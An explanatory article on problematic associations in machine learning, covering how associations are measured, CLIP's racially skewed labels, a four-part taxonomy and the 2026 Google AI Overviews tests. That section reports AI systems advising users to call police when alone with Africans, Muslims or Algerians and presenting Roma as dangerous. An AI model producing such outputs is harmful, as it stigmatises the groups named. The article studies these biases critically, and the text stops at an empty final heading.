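# Problematic Associations in Machine Learning and Generative AI: Definition, Taxonomy and Mitigation

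## What is an association in a machine learning model?

An association in a machine learning model is a statistical dependence between a group of people and a concept, found in the model's outputs or its internal representations. For example, an image generator has an association between women and brooms if it draws women with brooms more often than it draws men with brooms. Many associations are harmless. *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation* (Epstein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an association *problematic* when it reflects a long-standing negative narrative about the group.

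Two variables correlate when a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) describe learning correlations from data as the foundation of the field, so an association is not in itself a malfunction. A model that had not learned the link between brooms and floors would draw brooms badly. Training on the same pictures also teaches the model any link those pictures contain between brooms and women.

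### How a text-to-image model works

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of images and text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained its September 2026 image models on material from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, after filtering out some harmful content. In the simplest case, each training image has a caption.

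A text encoder turns the words into a list of numbers, called a vector, that the model can process. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) names CLIP and T5 as typical encoders. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Training moves the vector of each image closer to the vector of its own caption and further from the vectors of other captions, so the distances between vectors come to reflect how caption writers describe images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large public set of captioned images, points out that if many pictures of women come with derogatory text, CLIP will learn to link pictures of women with negative sentiment.

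Most well-known generators then produce the image by diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to an image and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as refining coarse structures into fine details. The prompt guides this process through "cross-attention" layers, which combine features of the text with features of the partly denoised image. Stable Diffusion and similar systems do this on a compressed version of the image because working on every pixel takes more computation.

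Steering the process towards the prompt is called guidance. The guiding information is often text, though *Generative Models* (2026) also lists reference images and category labels. In the common version, the network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and the system exaggerates the difference between the two estimates.

A prompt for an image leaves most details unspecified. "A woman with a hippopotamus" does not specify the woman's age, clothes, pose or surroundings, so the model fills them in based on what tended to accompany women and hippopotamuses in the training data. This is how associations that nobody asked for get into the picture.

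Two later interventions change the output. One is fine-tuning, further training of the finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, which according to Epstein and colleagues makes the output look more like those examples. The other is prompt rewriting, in which the provider changes the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the documentation for a version of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 generator that the company retired in March 2026, gives an example. A request for a "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph describing a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Customers could not turn off the rewriting.

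Rewriting a prompt can also change the people in a picture. In 2022, Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence that DALL·E 2 added words such as "black" or "woman" to prompts like "doctor", according to Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*. An outsider who types "doctor" into such a product and counts the results is therefore measuring the rewriter and the image model together. Newer products add more steps between the prompt and the picture. The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *System Card: ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Thinking mode* (2026) can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before it produces the final image.

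Not every image generator relies on diffusion alone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes that model's image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. The newsletter Interconnects reports a best guess that a diffusion model then finishes the image. The usual measures of association still apply, because they need only prompts and finished images.

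### Measuring an association in both directions

One can start from the group or from the concept. Starting from the group, the measure is the chance that concept *c* appears when the prompt names group *g*, minus the chance that it appears when the prompt names a comparison group *h*:

$$P(c \mid g) - P(c \mid h)$$

Starting from the concept, it is the share of group *g* among images of *c*, minus a reference share *r*:

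$$P(g \mid c) - r$$

Zero means no association, and a positive number means the concept and the group go together more than expected from the comparison.

Suppose Set A and Set B each have 100 images, 50 showing a woman and 50 showing a man, and 20 images in each set contain a broom. In Set A, 10 women and 10 men hold a broom. In Set B, 18 women and 2 men do.

| Invented example | Set A | Set B |
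|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Images with a broom | 20 | 20 |
| Women who hold a broom | 10 of 50 (20%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Men who hold a broom | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Group to concept: women minus men | 0 | +32 points |
| Women among broom images | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Concept to group: against an equal split | 0 | +40 points |

The two sets contain the same number of women and the same number of brooms, so counting each separately would not distinguish them. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines separate measures for how often groups appear and how often concepts appear with them. "Representation bias" is the largest gap between any group's share of the images and a target share. "Association bias" is the largest difference, across all groups and concepts, between how often a concept occurs with a group and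 how often it occurs without that group. With an equal split as the target, both broom sets have a representation bias of zero, but Set B has an association bias of 0.32.

In a fixed pile of images the two directions cannot disagree about the sign, provided that the comparison group is everyone outside *g* and the reference share is *g*'s own share of the pile, *p*. Bayes' rule then gives:

$$P(g \mid c) - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{P(c)}\,\big[P(c \mid g) - P(c \mid \text{not } g)\big]$$

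For Set B that is 0.25 / 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.40, as in the table. For a generator, however, the tester has to run two separate experiments. In the first, the tester repeatedly prompts for "a woman" and "a man" and counts brooms. In the second, the tester prompts for "a person holding a broom" and counts women. The algebra does not guarantee that the two results will be consistent, so a result in one direction is weak evidence about the other.

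The choice of reference share can reverse a conclusion. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Men make up 56% of the people in COCO's oven images, which is 6 percentage points above an equal split and would suggest an association between men and ovens. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are roughly 71% of the people overall, and their share in oven images is about 15 points below that. Men are therefore underrepresented in oven images, although an earlier, widely used metric indicated the opposite.

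There is no agreed reference share for generators. When OpenAI tested its models on prompts for individuals that didn't specify sex, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", 86% of the people generated by DALL·E 3 and 79% of those generated by GPT-4o were male. Compared with an equal split, those are associations of 36 and 29 percentage points. OpenAI adds that its data does not point to a single "correct" balance, so anyone who reports such a number has to state what they compared it with.

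The direction of an association also affects how to repair it. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined a model whose predictions put men in 83% of keyboard images, compared with 70% in the training data. This is bias amplification, in which an association is stronger in a model's output than in its training data. The model predicted keyboards too rarely on images of men (0.20% of the time, when the true figure was 0.32%), but it predicted a man on 78% of keyboard images, when the true figure was 70%. The error was mainly in predicting gender, so retraining the object detector would not have fixed it. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) concludes that if a knife in the picture makes a captioning model more likely to write "woman", the training set needs more men with knives.

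### From word lists to faces to generated pictures

Concern about associations began with text. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, from Princeton CITP, describes a word embedding as a mapping of each word to a point in a space of, say, 300 dimensions, where words with similar meanings are near each other. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to find which other words were close together. In the original test, people sort words under time pressure, and a faster response to a pairing counts as a sign that they link the two ideas. The embedding version measures closeness in the space instead of reaction time.

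The calculation resembles the group-to-concept measure. The test scores each word in two target lists, such as flowers and insects, by taking the word's average similarity to a list of pleasant words minus its average similarity to a list of unpleasant ones. It then expresses the difference between the two target lists in standard deviations. The maximum is 2.0, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

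In GloVe, a word embedding trained on web text, flowers and insects differed by a score of 1.50 in their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. European American and African American first names differed by 1.41. The same procedure therefore found a link between African American names and unpleasantness nearly as strong as the one between insects and unpleasantness. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with human ones, since an embedding has no individual test subjects. They also had to drop some names that were too rare in the corpus. Neither point weakens the basic finding much. The 2017 version in *Science*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, dropped the word "necessarily" from the title and is called *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

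The public had already seen a much cruder case in images in 2015, when Google's Photos app, which tags uploaded pictures automatically, labelled a Black couple as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled", and the BBC, in *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, quoted an executive who promised longer-term work on risky labels and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The same article mentions that the app had recently been tagging dogs as horses, which is a similar classification mistake but hurt nobody.

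Google responded to the error by deleting the labels for gorilla, chimp, chimpanzee and monkey, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), which covered a similar error by Facebook on a video. OECD's *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023) reported that both companies' photo apps had gorilla recognition disabled eight years after the original incident. This prevents the offensive label, but it also prevents the apps from finding photos of gorillas.

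CLIP let researchers test for such errors deliberately, because its users can write their own labels. The 2021 paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), included a test on 10,000 face photographs from a dataset called FairFace, and Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, set out the results in a short companion paper. For each face the model had to choose among 14 labels that combined race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). It gave 4.9% of all the faces a non-human label. The rates by race were far apart:

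| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

With White faces as the comparison group, the association between Black faces and non-human labels is 8.9 percentage points. For crime labels it is minus 8.5 points, meaning that Black faces received these labels less often than White faces, contrary to the familiar stereotype. Male faces received crime labels more often than female faces, as expected (16.5% versus 9.8%).

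These rates depend heavily on the list of labels. Among faces aged 10 to 19, 29.5% received a crime or non-human label. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", the figure fell to 14.7%, so part of the original rate came from the lack of a better label. Some associations appear only among less probable labels. The model's most probable labels for photographs of both male and female members of Congress included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When the researchers included labels with a probability as low as 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

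Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, turned this kind of probe into a standard procedure. They call a label association harmful when a picture of a person gets a mistaken label that is offensive or derogatory or that leads to stereotypes. The procedure sorts a classifier's labels into Human, Non-Human and Crime, takes the five likeliest labels for each picture, and reports how often each group receives at least one harmful label above a given confidence. The sorting has to depend on the subject of the picture. For example, earlier efforts to clean up ImageNet, a standard image collection, had marked "gorilla" as safe, which is right for a photograph of a gorilla but not for one of a person. In everyday scenes, "dog" and "cat" needed their own category because people may be holding pets.

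Goyal and colleagues compared training methods and found none that was clearly best. Models trained without human-supplied labels made the fewest harmful associations on close-up faces. On more varied scenes, models trained on Instagram pictures were among the worst regardless of method, and the researchers suspect that the content of the data matters more for these scenes than the training method.

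An auditor can read in advance the list of labels a classifier chooses from, but a generator has no such list. When Epstein and colleagues gave the prompt "A woman with a hippopotamus" to an early research version of Emu, Meta's image generator, it drew a hippopotamus with human features. Nobody would want to block the word "woman" or "hippopotamus", because the fault was in the pairing, which became visible only in the finished picture.

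*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of harm, following earlier work by Barocas and colleagues. *Allocative harm* occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group. *Representational harm* lies in how a system portrays the group. The paper's example is a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when people search for African American names. This is a representational harm because the search engine repeats a stereotype, even if no lender ever sees the advertisements. If a lender does see them and turns an applicant down as a result, the harm is also allocative.

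The same association can harm both how a group is portrayed and how opportunities are allocated. The embedding test used some names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In the embedding, those names were also closer to pleasant words. A hiring tool built on such an embedding could carry this bias into decisions about who gets an interview, although the test did not show any tool doing so.

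An association can be accurate and still cause representational harm. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show women in that proportion. They would leave that decision to the people it affects, among others. They note that Google had already changed its results to show more women, so it had chosen a reference share other than women's actual share of CEOs.

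## What makes an association problematic rather than merely a correlation?

A measurement can show that a model's output links a group with a concept, but not whether the link is problematic. A model may associate anglers with fish as strongly as it associates women with brooms. Epstein and colleagues distinguish such cases by the group's history. They define a problematic association as a link between a group and a concept, whether explicit or implicit, that repeats a long-standing negative narrative about that group.

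### The definition, clause by clause

A *link* is any connection between the group and the concept in the output, whether or not anyone intended it and however rarely it occurs. Unlike statistical measures of association, this definition does not require a comparison group. Suppose an image generator merges people with hippopotamuses in a quarter of its pictures of women and a quarter of its pictures of men. Statistically, there is no association between women and hippopotamuses, because the rate is the same for both groups. The pictures of women would still repeat an old insult about women's bodies, while the pictures of men mostly would not.

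Epstein and colleagues would count those pictures of women as faults, because their annotators judge each image by itself. One of their three worked examples, the merging of people with sheep, hardly concerns a particular group. They explain it by the use of "sheep" as an insult for someone who is weak or follows others without thinking. So in practice the term covers some single images that repeat a narrative, as well as differences between groups.

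The link is *explicit* when the model draws a person with dehumanising features, such as an animal's ears. It is *implicit* when the background, the pose or a prop suggests the association. For example, the link would be implicit in a picture of a woman with a fully human body crouching in a muddy river in the same position as the hippopotamus beside her. Implicit links are harder to find automatically, since a detector for animal ears and tails would miss this picture.

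To define the *group*, the paper starts from US anti-discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal laws add age and disability, and some states add characteristics such as veteran status or source of income. The researchers worked on groups in the United States and suggest human rights treaties as a basis for other countries. They write mainly about marginalised communities, but one of their examples links white people with red, sunburned necks, so the group does not have to be a minority.

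The *concept* can be harmless by itself, like a dog or a vegetable, or bad, like terrorism. In either case, whether the pairing is objectionable depends on the *long-standing negative narrative*. Epstein and colleagues take their evidence for such narratives from historical and sociological scholarship. They cite Leo Chavez's *The Latino Threat* for the narrative that links Latinos with drug dealing, for example, and Peter Morey and Amina Yaqin's *Framing Muslims* for the one that links Muslims with terrorism. They also consulted experts inside and outside Meta. They expect a model that repeats such a narrative to hurt people who have lived with it and to influence outsiders who may have no evidence that it is false.

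The paper is not quite consistent about how long-standing a narrative must be. It uses "long-standing" in its definition, but later recommends protecting groups even when no narrative about them has been widely documented, because new narratives can develop over time. Under the strict reading, a critic can dispute a claim of harm by examining the historical record. The looser reading lets a developer act on a slur that spread online last month, but only on their own judgement. The difference matters most for nationalities, since a war or a news story can quickly change a nationality's reputation.

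### Prejudice as a sense of group position

The focus on groups comes from the American sociologist Herbert Blumer. In his 1958 article *Race Prejudice as a Sense of Group Position*, he argued that prejudice is better understood as a view of where one's own group stands in relation to another than as a feeling, such as dislike, that one person has towards members of another race. He described four feelings that go with this view in a dominant group: that its members are superior, that the other group is by nature different and alien, that certain privileges belong to the dominant group, and that the other group wants to take those privileges.

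This account suits the study of models better than one based on personal dislike, because an auditor can check whether an image generator puts one group in a lower position than another but cannot inspect any feelings it might have. Epstein and colleagues therefore look for representations that are demeaning or offensive "to specific groups and not to others", and they extend Blumer's idea from race to marginalised communities in general.

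Some of the four feelings are easier to recognise in a picture than others. Drawing a person as an animal presents them as inferior, and drawing them as a visitor from space presents them as alien. Pictures of a group as criminals or terrorists express fear. A claim to privilege would rarely be visible in a single image, but it might appear across many images in who is drawn as the boss and who as the cleaner.

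Blumer's account also adds a comparison between groups, which the wording of the definition lacks. A tester can only find out whether a model ranks Algerians below Italians by looking at the output for both. The usual method is a group-swap test, which runs the same prompt with only the named group changed. By this standard, a generator that merges men and women with hippopotamuses equally often is a borderline case, because it treats the groups alike but the result is more insulting to one of them.

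Whether an association is problematic does not depend on intent. Epstein and colleagues point to research on implicit prejudice, which the sociologist Lincoln Quillian reviewed in 2006. People store past associations with racial groups in memory, and these can affect later decisions even when the person consciously rejects the stereotype. A model trained on old pictures is only loosely comparable, but in both cases looking for intent would miss the problem.

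### What makes a correlation spurious

Machine learning researchers had been calling unwanted correlations *spurious*. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. It may arise by chance or because a third variable drives the other two. A popular test of causation is to imagine an intervention that changes one variable and ask whether the other would change too.

In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness therefore correlate, but the correlation is spurious because lighting up the harbour would not raise the tide. It is still useful, since someone could predict the tide fairly well by measuring the light. A correlation between the moon's phase and air pollution is spurious because it comes from an unlucky sample, and it disappears when someone collects a new one.

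The statistical definition is hard to apply in machine learning because models learn from a fixed collection of data, in which nobody can intervene. To find out what researchers use instead, Bell and Wang retrieved 713 papers that mentioned spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts. They developed four criteria from 65 papers: 16 frequently cited works and the 49 relevant papers in a random sample of 200. They then applied the criteria to the rest of the collection, which added 222 papers. Of the resulting 287 papers, only 12 relied on a causal definition.

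One of their examples shows how the criteria differ. Zech and colleagues (2018) examined a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Its position varied slightly between hospitals, so it indicated which hospital the X-ray came from, and therefore how common pneumonia was there. The model is problematic under all four criteria, but for different reasons. The last column of the table applies the same criteria to an image generator that mostly draws nurses as women.

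| Criterion | Papers | Objection to the X-ray model | Objection to drawing nurses as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability: the correlation should hold in new data | 126 (44%) | Another hospital may place the token elsewhere | None, as long as most nurses are women |
| Relevance: it should matter to the task | 104 (36%) | A metal token has nothing to do with lungs | Being a woman is not part of a nurse's job |
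| Harmfulness: it should not cause harm | 80 (28%) | Patients could get a wrong diagnosis | It reinforces a stereotype |
| Human-likeness: a human would use it | 53 (18%) | A doctor would not diagnose from the token | None, since many people picture a woman too |
| Causal definition | 12 (4%) | The token does not cause pneumonia | Perhaps none, if social norms steer women into nursing |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a paper can use several criteria. They reflect how researchers justify their work in papers that use this vocabulary, which may differ from what developers do when they fix a product.

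A correlation can be problematic without being spurious. The link between women and nursing generalises well, resembles human thinking and may even be causal, so a developer who removed only correlations that are spurious in those senses would keep it. The correlation with the metal token is spurious by every criterion but not problematic, because it involves no narrative about any group of people.

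Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder", because it depends on what the developer wanted the model to learn. Whether an association is problematic depends less on the developer. A company might be happy for its image generator to draw cleaners as Latina women, but that would not change whether the pictures repeat an old narrative about Latinas.

### Accuracy and harm are separate questions

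If accurate associations were always harmless and inaccurate ones always harmful, it would be enough to check a model against statistics. Cases exist for all four combinations:

| | Little or no harm to a group | Harm to a group |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflects the world** | Anglers and the fish they catch | Women and nursing, men and running companies; minorities and online abuse |
| **Does not reflect the world** | Women and blond hair in CelebA | Black people and the label "gorilla" |

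The ImageNet collection has a category for the tench, a freshwater fish. Bell and Wang reproduce a picture from it of a person posing proudly with a catch. A model that learned from many such pictures to expect a person next to a tench would have learned something true about how people photograph fish. This association could lead to mistakes about tench in the water, but it would hardly be demeaning to anglers.

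In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, 95% of the images of blond people show women. Models trained on these images to recognise hair colour therefore tend to use gender as a clue. The imbalance reflects which celebrities are in the dataset, since blond people in general are unlikely to be 95% women. According to Bell and Wang, researchers consider the correlation spurious because it involves a protected attribute, though it is unlikely to cause significant representational harm. It might still cause errors on blond men, and those errors could make it harmful if the task were more important than naming a hair colour.

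In the nursing and company leadership cases, the harm comes from the image itself. Most nurses worldwide are women, and most chief executives of S&P 500 companies are men. Bell and Wang call these stable facts "in some sense", but say one could still rightly criticise an image generator that showed only female nurses and male chief executives for reinforcing stereotypes. They see a choice between showing occupations as they are today and as they might become.

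Many minority groups receive a great deal of online abuse, so comments that mention them really are more likely to be abusive. A filter that learns this correlation will also penalise harmless comments that mention these groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, compared with 50 of 1,000 other comments. A comment containing the word is then six times as likely to be abusive, but a filter that deleted every such comment would remove 700 harmless ones, many of them probably written by gay people. Bell and Wang cite Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021), who found that detection systems often rate neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

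The filter relies on a correlation that is accurate for comments in general, but it goes wrong by applying that correlation to each comment separately. A generator that draws nurses as women does not make this error, because its output does not describe any actual nurse. More accurate training data would therefore not help in either case. The filter needs to use the rest of the comment as well, and the developers of the generator need to decide what proportion of the nurses it draws should be women.

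The harmful column is also wider than the definition of a problematic association. Epstein and colleagues describe the distribution of groups across occupations as an important concern of earlier research, but say that negative narratives can also appear in other ways. They list low-wage work as a janitor or house cleaner as a marginalising association, but nursing is a respected profession. Whether drawing women as nurses repeats a *negative* narrative therefore depends on whether one takes the narrative to be "women assist and men decide" or "women are caring", which sounds like praise.

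### Google's advice on being alone with someone

In August 2026 people began running group-swap tests on Google Search, though most did not use that term. On 20 August, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026), written for the news site Futurism, followed up a Reddit user's discovery. When Tangermann and Christian searched for "I'm alone with an African", Google's answer told users who felt unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe space and call 911. It added that being alone with another person is a concern only if you feel threatened, but then went back to advising users to call emergency services and leave the area. A search that named an Indian gave similar advice. *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that for the same query about a Brit, Google suggested offering tea and remarking on the weather.

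The search researcher Bhaskar Mitra saw an Instagram post about the query "am alone with a muslim". In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) describes reproducing the harmful answer and then failing to get a harmful answer for "christian" or "hindu".

The story reached France on 23 August through a video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout. Saliou (2026) describes it in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, written for the technology site Next. When the comedian typed in French that she was alone with an Italian, Google's summary encouraged her to enjoy the Italian charm but to listen to her intuition if she did not feel safe. For an Algerian, the summary gave the numbers for calling the police or texting for help in its second sentence. Both answers mentioned safety, but the one about the Algerian did so earlier and more strongly.

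News reports named several products, sometimes interchangeably. *AI Overviews* are the summaries that Google places above its search results. *AI Mode* is a chatbot-like interface within Google Search that users must click to enter. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* distinguishes AI Mode from Gemini, Google's stand-alone chatbot. The first reports and the French video were about AI Overviews, as was the comparison of a Norwegian with a Somali that Hajdari (2026) described for Euronews.

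The newspaper *Charente Libre* found the same pattern in AI Mode, according to a summary of its test on the news site Bladi.net, *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026). The French sentence "I am alone with a Moroccan" contains no question and no sign of fear, but AI Mode asked whether the user felt threatened and gave three emergency and support numbers, including one for female victims of violence. When the newspaper changed "Moroccan" to "Spaniard", AI Mode offered help with learning the language, working together or flirting, and gave a Spanish phrase for inviting someone for a coffee or a beer.

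| Tester | Product | Warning | Friendly, neutral or milder answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann and Christian | AI Overviews | African, Indian | British, according to Shopifreaks |
| Mitra | AI Overviews | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Alicia C'est Tout | AI Overviews | Algerian | Italian |
| Users, as Hajdari describes | AI Overviews | Somali | Norwegian |
| *Charente Libre* | AI Mode | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian | Spanish, Salvadoran, Mexican, French |

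These tests show that the effect occurred, but not how often. Mitra explains that search results almost certainly vary by user, time and place, and that Google may also choose at random among several possible answers. If the warning appeared at random half the time for every nationality, someone who searched once for an Algerian and once for an Italian would see a warning for the Algerian alone in 25% of attempts, even without bias. People also tend to post striking results. Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because separate testers in two languages found warnings for Africans and Muslims and friendlier answers for Europeans. Estimating the size of the effect would require repeating each query many times from different places.

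The word "alone" cannot explain the pattern either. It may well suggest danger, but it was in every version of the query. In the answer about a Nigerian, AI Mode recommended a public place or a room with a lock, but it also warned the user not to share bank details, money or identity documents. That warning has little to do with being alone, and the query did not mention money. General caution about strangers would not explain why AI Mode gave this warning for a Nigerian and a list of conversation topics for a Salvadoran, but a familiar narrative about Nigerian fraudsters would.

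Saliou repeated the experiment on the Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each seemed, to varying degrees, to favour the Western nationalities she tried and disfavour several African ones. All three presented *gitans*, a French word for Roma people, as dangerous from the outset, which Saliou attributes to how common anti-Roma racism is. Imperatrice (2026) also tried several models and nationalities in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, an article for the site Numerama. Since Saliou found similar problems in other companies' models, the cause cannot lie only in how Google's search engine selects web pages for its summaries.

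Shopifreaks quotes Google as saying that the results "aren't what they should be" and reports that the company was working on improvements. On 25 August, *Google corrige busca com IA* (Fraga, 2026) reported that Google had corrected the search. The most specific description of the change is in Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), which says that within days the same queries produced neutral answers asking for more context. AI agents wrote and published that article without a human reading it first.

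The correction may not have covered every group. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that AI Overviews were again giving sharply different advice when a single word changed. The headline means "With a Belarusian, relax; with an Avar, look for the police". Avars are an ethnic group from the Caucasus. Life.ru receives Russian state funding, and a single report from it is weak evidence. The claim is still plausible, because nationalities, ethnic groups and religions have thousands of names across many languages, and a fix for the queries that journalists reported would not necessarily cover the rest.

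The case easily fits most of the definition. Nationality and religion define the groups, danger is the concept, and the swap reveals the link. The link is implicit because the answers gave emergency numbers without stating that Algerians are dangerous. The 2024 paper includes the link between Muslims and terrorism among its examples, but it is less clear which long-standing narrative lies behind a warning about Indians. Someone who insisted on a long-standing narrative might have to call this a biased answer but not a problematic association, which is a good reason to prefer the looser reading of the definition.

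*Charente Libre* also got an answer that matches the definition only superficially. When the newspaper named a Corsican, AI Mode raised the possibility that the user meant a Cursinu, a Corsican breed of dog. Linking an ethnic group with dogs would be a serious fault if it repeated an old insult. Here the link seems to come from the ambiguity of the word, and a user who knew the breed might have found the answer helpful. A count of answers that link people with animals would include this one, and only someone who knows the history could exclude it.

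### Can an accurate portrayal be a fault?

Le Fil IA presents the Google affair as a conflict between statistical accuracy and the risk of stigmatising people. This reflects a common objection that if a model has learned a true fact about the world, people who dislike its output should object to the state of the world rather than to the model.

The objection does not fit the Google case well, even if some groups commit more violence than others. Suppose 1 in 10,000 meetings with members of one group is dangerous, and 2 in 10,000 with members of another. The second group's risk is twice as high, but a warning shown only for that group would be needless in 9,998 of 10,000 meetings, and accurate advice for the two groups would be almost identical. Changing the advice from a coffee to the police exaggerates any realistic difference. The filter that deletes harmless comments containing the word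 "gay" has a similar flaw, since it treats a higher rate as decisive in each individual case.

In their taxonomy, Epstein and colleagues list the association between immigrants and illegal status as a form of misidentification. The association has some basis in fact, since some immigrants do lack legal status, but a picture that shows the typical immigrant being arrested at a border would misrepresent the many who have it.

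Images of nurses and chief executives are harder cases, because their gender skew may reflect the actual workforce. One reply is that generators often exaggerate the skew here as well. If nine in ten nurses are women, an accurate generator would show a man in one picture in ten, so a generator that never draws a male nurse can't be defended as accurate. But this reply doesn't apply when the generator matches the workforce exactly.

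Someone who requests a picture of a nurse for a hospital leaflet wants a plausible nurse, and a man is as plausible as a woman, so workforce statistics do not determine which the generator should draw. A million such pictures may also affect what children think a nurse looks like, as Epstein and colleagues fear for people who have no other evidence. Matching the workforce is a decision too, because the provider has to choose a country and a year. It may be a reasonable decision, but it needs a justification beyond accuracy.

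The objection holds where the user wants information. A chart of nurses by sex should show the real proportions, and a picture of a particular historical meeting should show the people who were there. A provider that changed these to avoid a stereotype would misinform its users and might hide the inequality that critics of stereotypes want people to notice. The definition makes no exception for such requests, which is a weakness. Applied literally, it could classify an accurate illustration for a history book about racist caricature as problematic, because the illustration reproduces the kind of link that the definition describes.

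### Flattering stereotypes

The definition refers to *negative* narratives, but the taxonomy includes several flattering ones. Its fourth category, portrayals of a group as distant from the norm, includes "especially hard working", "especially athletic" and "too perfect". Epstein and colleagues give the examples of portraying Asians as perfect and Jewish people as geniuses. Someone who knew only the definition might therefore pass a generator that always drew Asian students with top marks, even though it fits the taxonomy.

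The two can be reconciled if "negative" applies to the narrative as a whole and not to the trait. Intelligence is a good trait, but a story in which Jewish people are all unusually clever can still present them as a different kind of people, and antisemites have long combined it with stories about secret power. Blumer's account supports this reading, because he treated the sense that another group is alien as a separate part of prejudice from the sense that it is inferior.

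Under this interpretation, almost any trait that a model links with one group more than with others could count as setting that group apart, and the term would then be much less useful for deciding what to fix first. A model that often draws Kenyans as runners may be reproducing a harmful idea about African bodies, or it may have learned from photographs of marathons. The definition works better if the person who objects to an association has to name the narrative behind it and explain how that narrative demeans or excludes the group. Someone could do this for the stereotype of Asians as perfect students, since it can make a struggling student seem like an exception and leave them without help.

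The friendly answers in the Google case would be a good test of what makes an association problematic. Charm for the Italian, tea and weather for the Brit, and volcanoes for the Salvadoran are all stereotypes, and a model that treated people as individuals would have produced none of them. The tea stereotype probably does the British no harm. The charm stereotype is less clear-cut, because the answer about the Italian assumed that a woman alone with him would be interested in romance, when she could have been there as his doctor, for example.

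## What are the four categories of problematic association?

Epstein and colleagues sort problematic associations into four categories to help developers find them and choose a fix. Two categories cover cases where a model merges people with something nonhuman, and the other two cover what a picture suggests about a group.

| Category | Examples in the paper | Acceptable output, where the paper states one |
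|---|---|---|
| 1. People merged with animals or mythological creatures | Black people as monkeys; Jewish people as rats or the devil; Muslims as snakes; women as whales or hippopotamuses; Native Americans as "savages" | Two distinct beings |
| 2. People merged with food or objects | Gay men as fruits; people with disabilities as vegetables | A person who holds or eats the food |
| 3. Groups tied to negative concepts | Black people and crime; Latinos and drug dealing; Muslims and terrorism; any group and laziness or low-wage cleaning | |
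| 4. Groups shown as distant from the norm | Asians as perfect; Jewish people as geniuses; immigrants and illegal status; transgender people and the wrong gender | |

A year before the taxonomy appeared, Meta (2023) described the same problem in recommendation systems, which can pair two harmless topics in an offensive way. For example, a feed might suggest videos of monkeys to someone who has just read about a Black politician. In 2022 the company formed a team from its civil rights, engineering, research, policy and product departments, and the team reviewed the interest topics the company's systems used. Unlike a feed, which can only place two things side by side, an image generator can also fuse them into one body, and half of the taxonomy deals with that fault.

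### People merged with animals, food or objects

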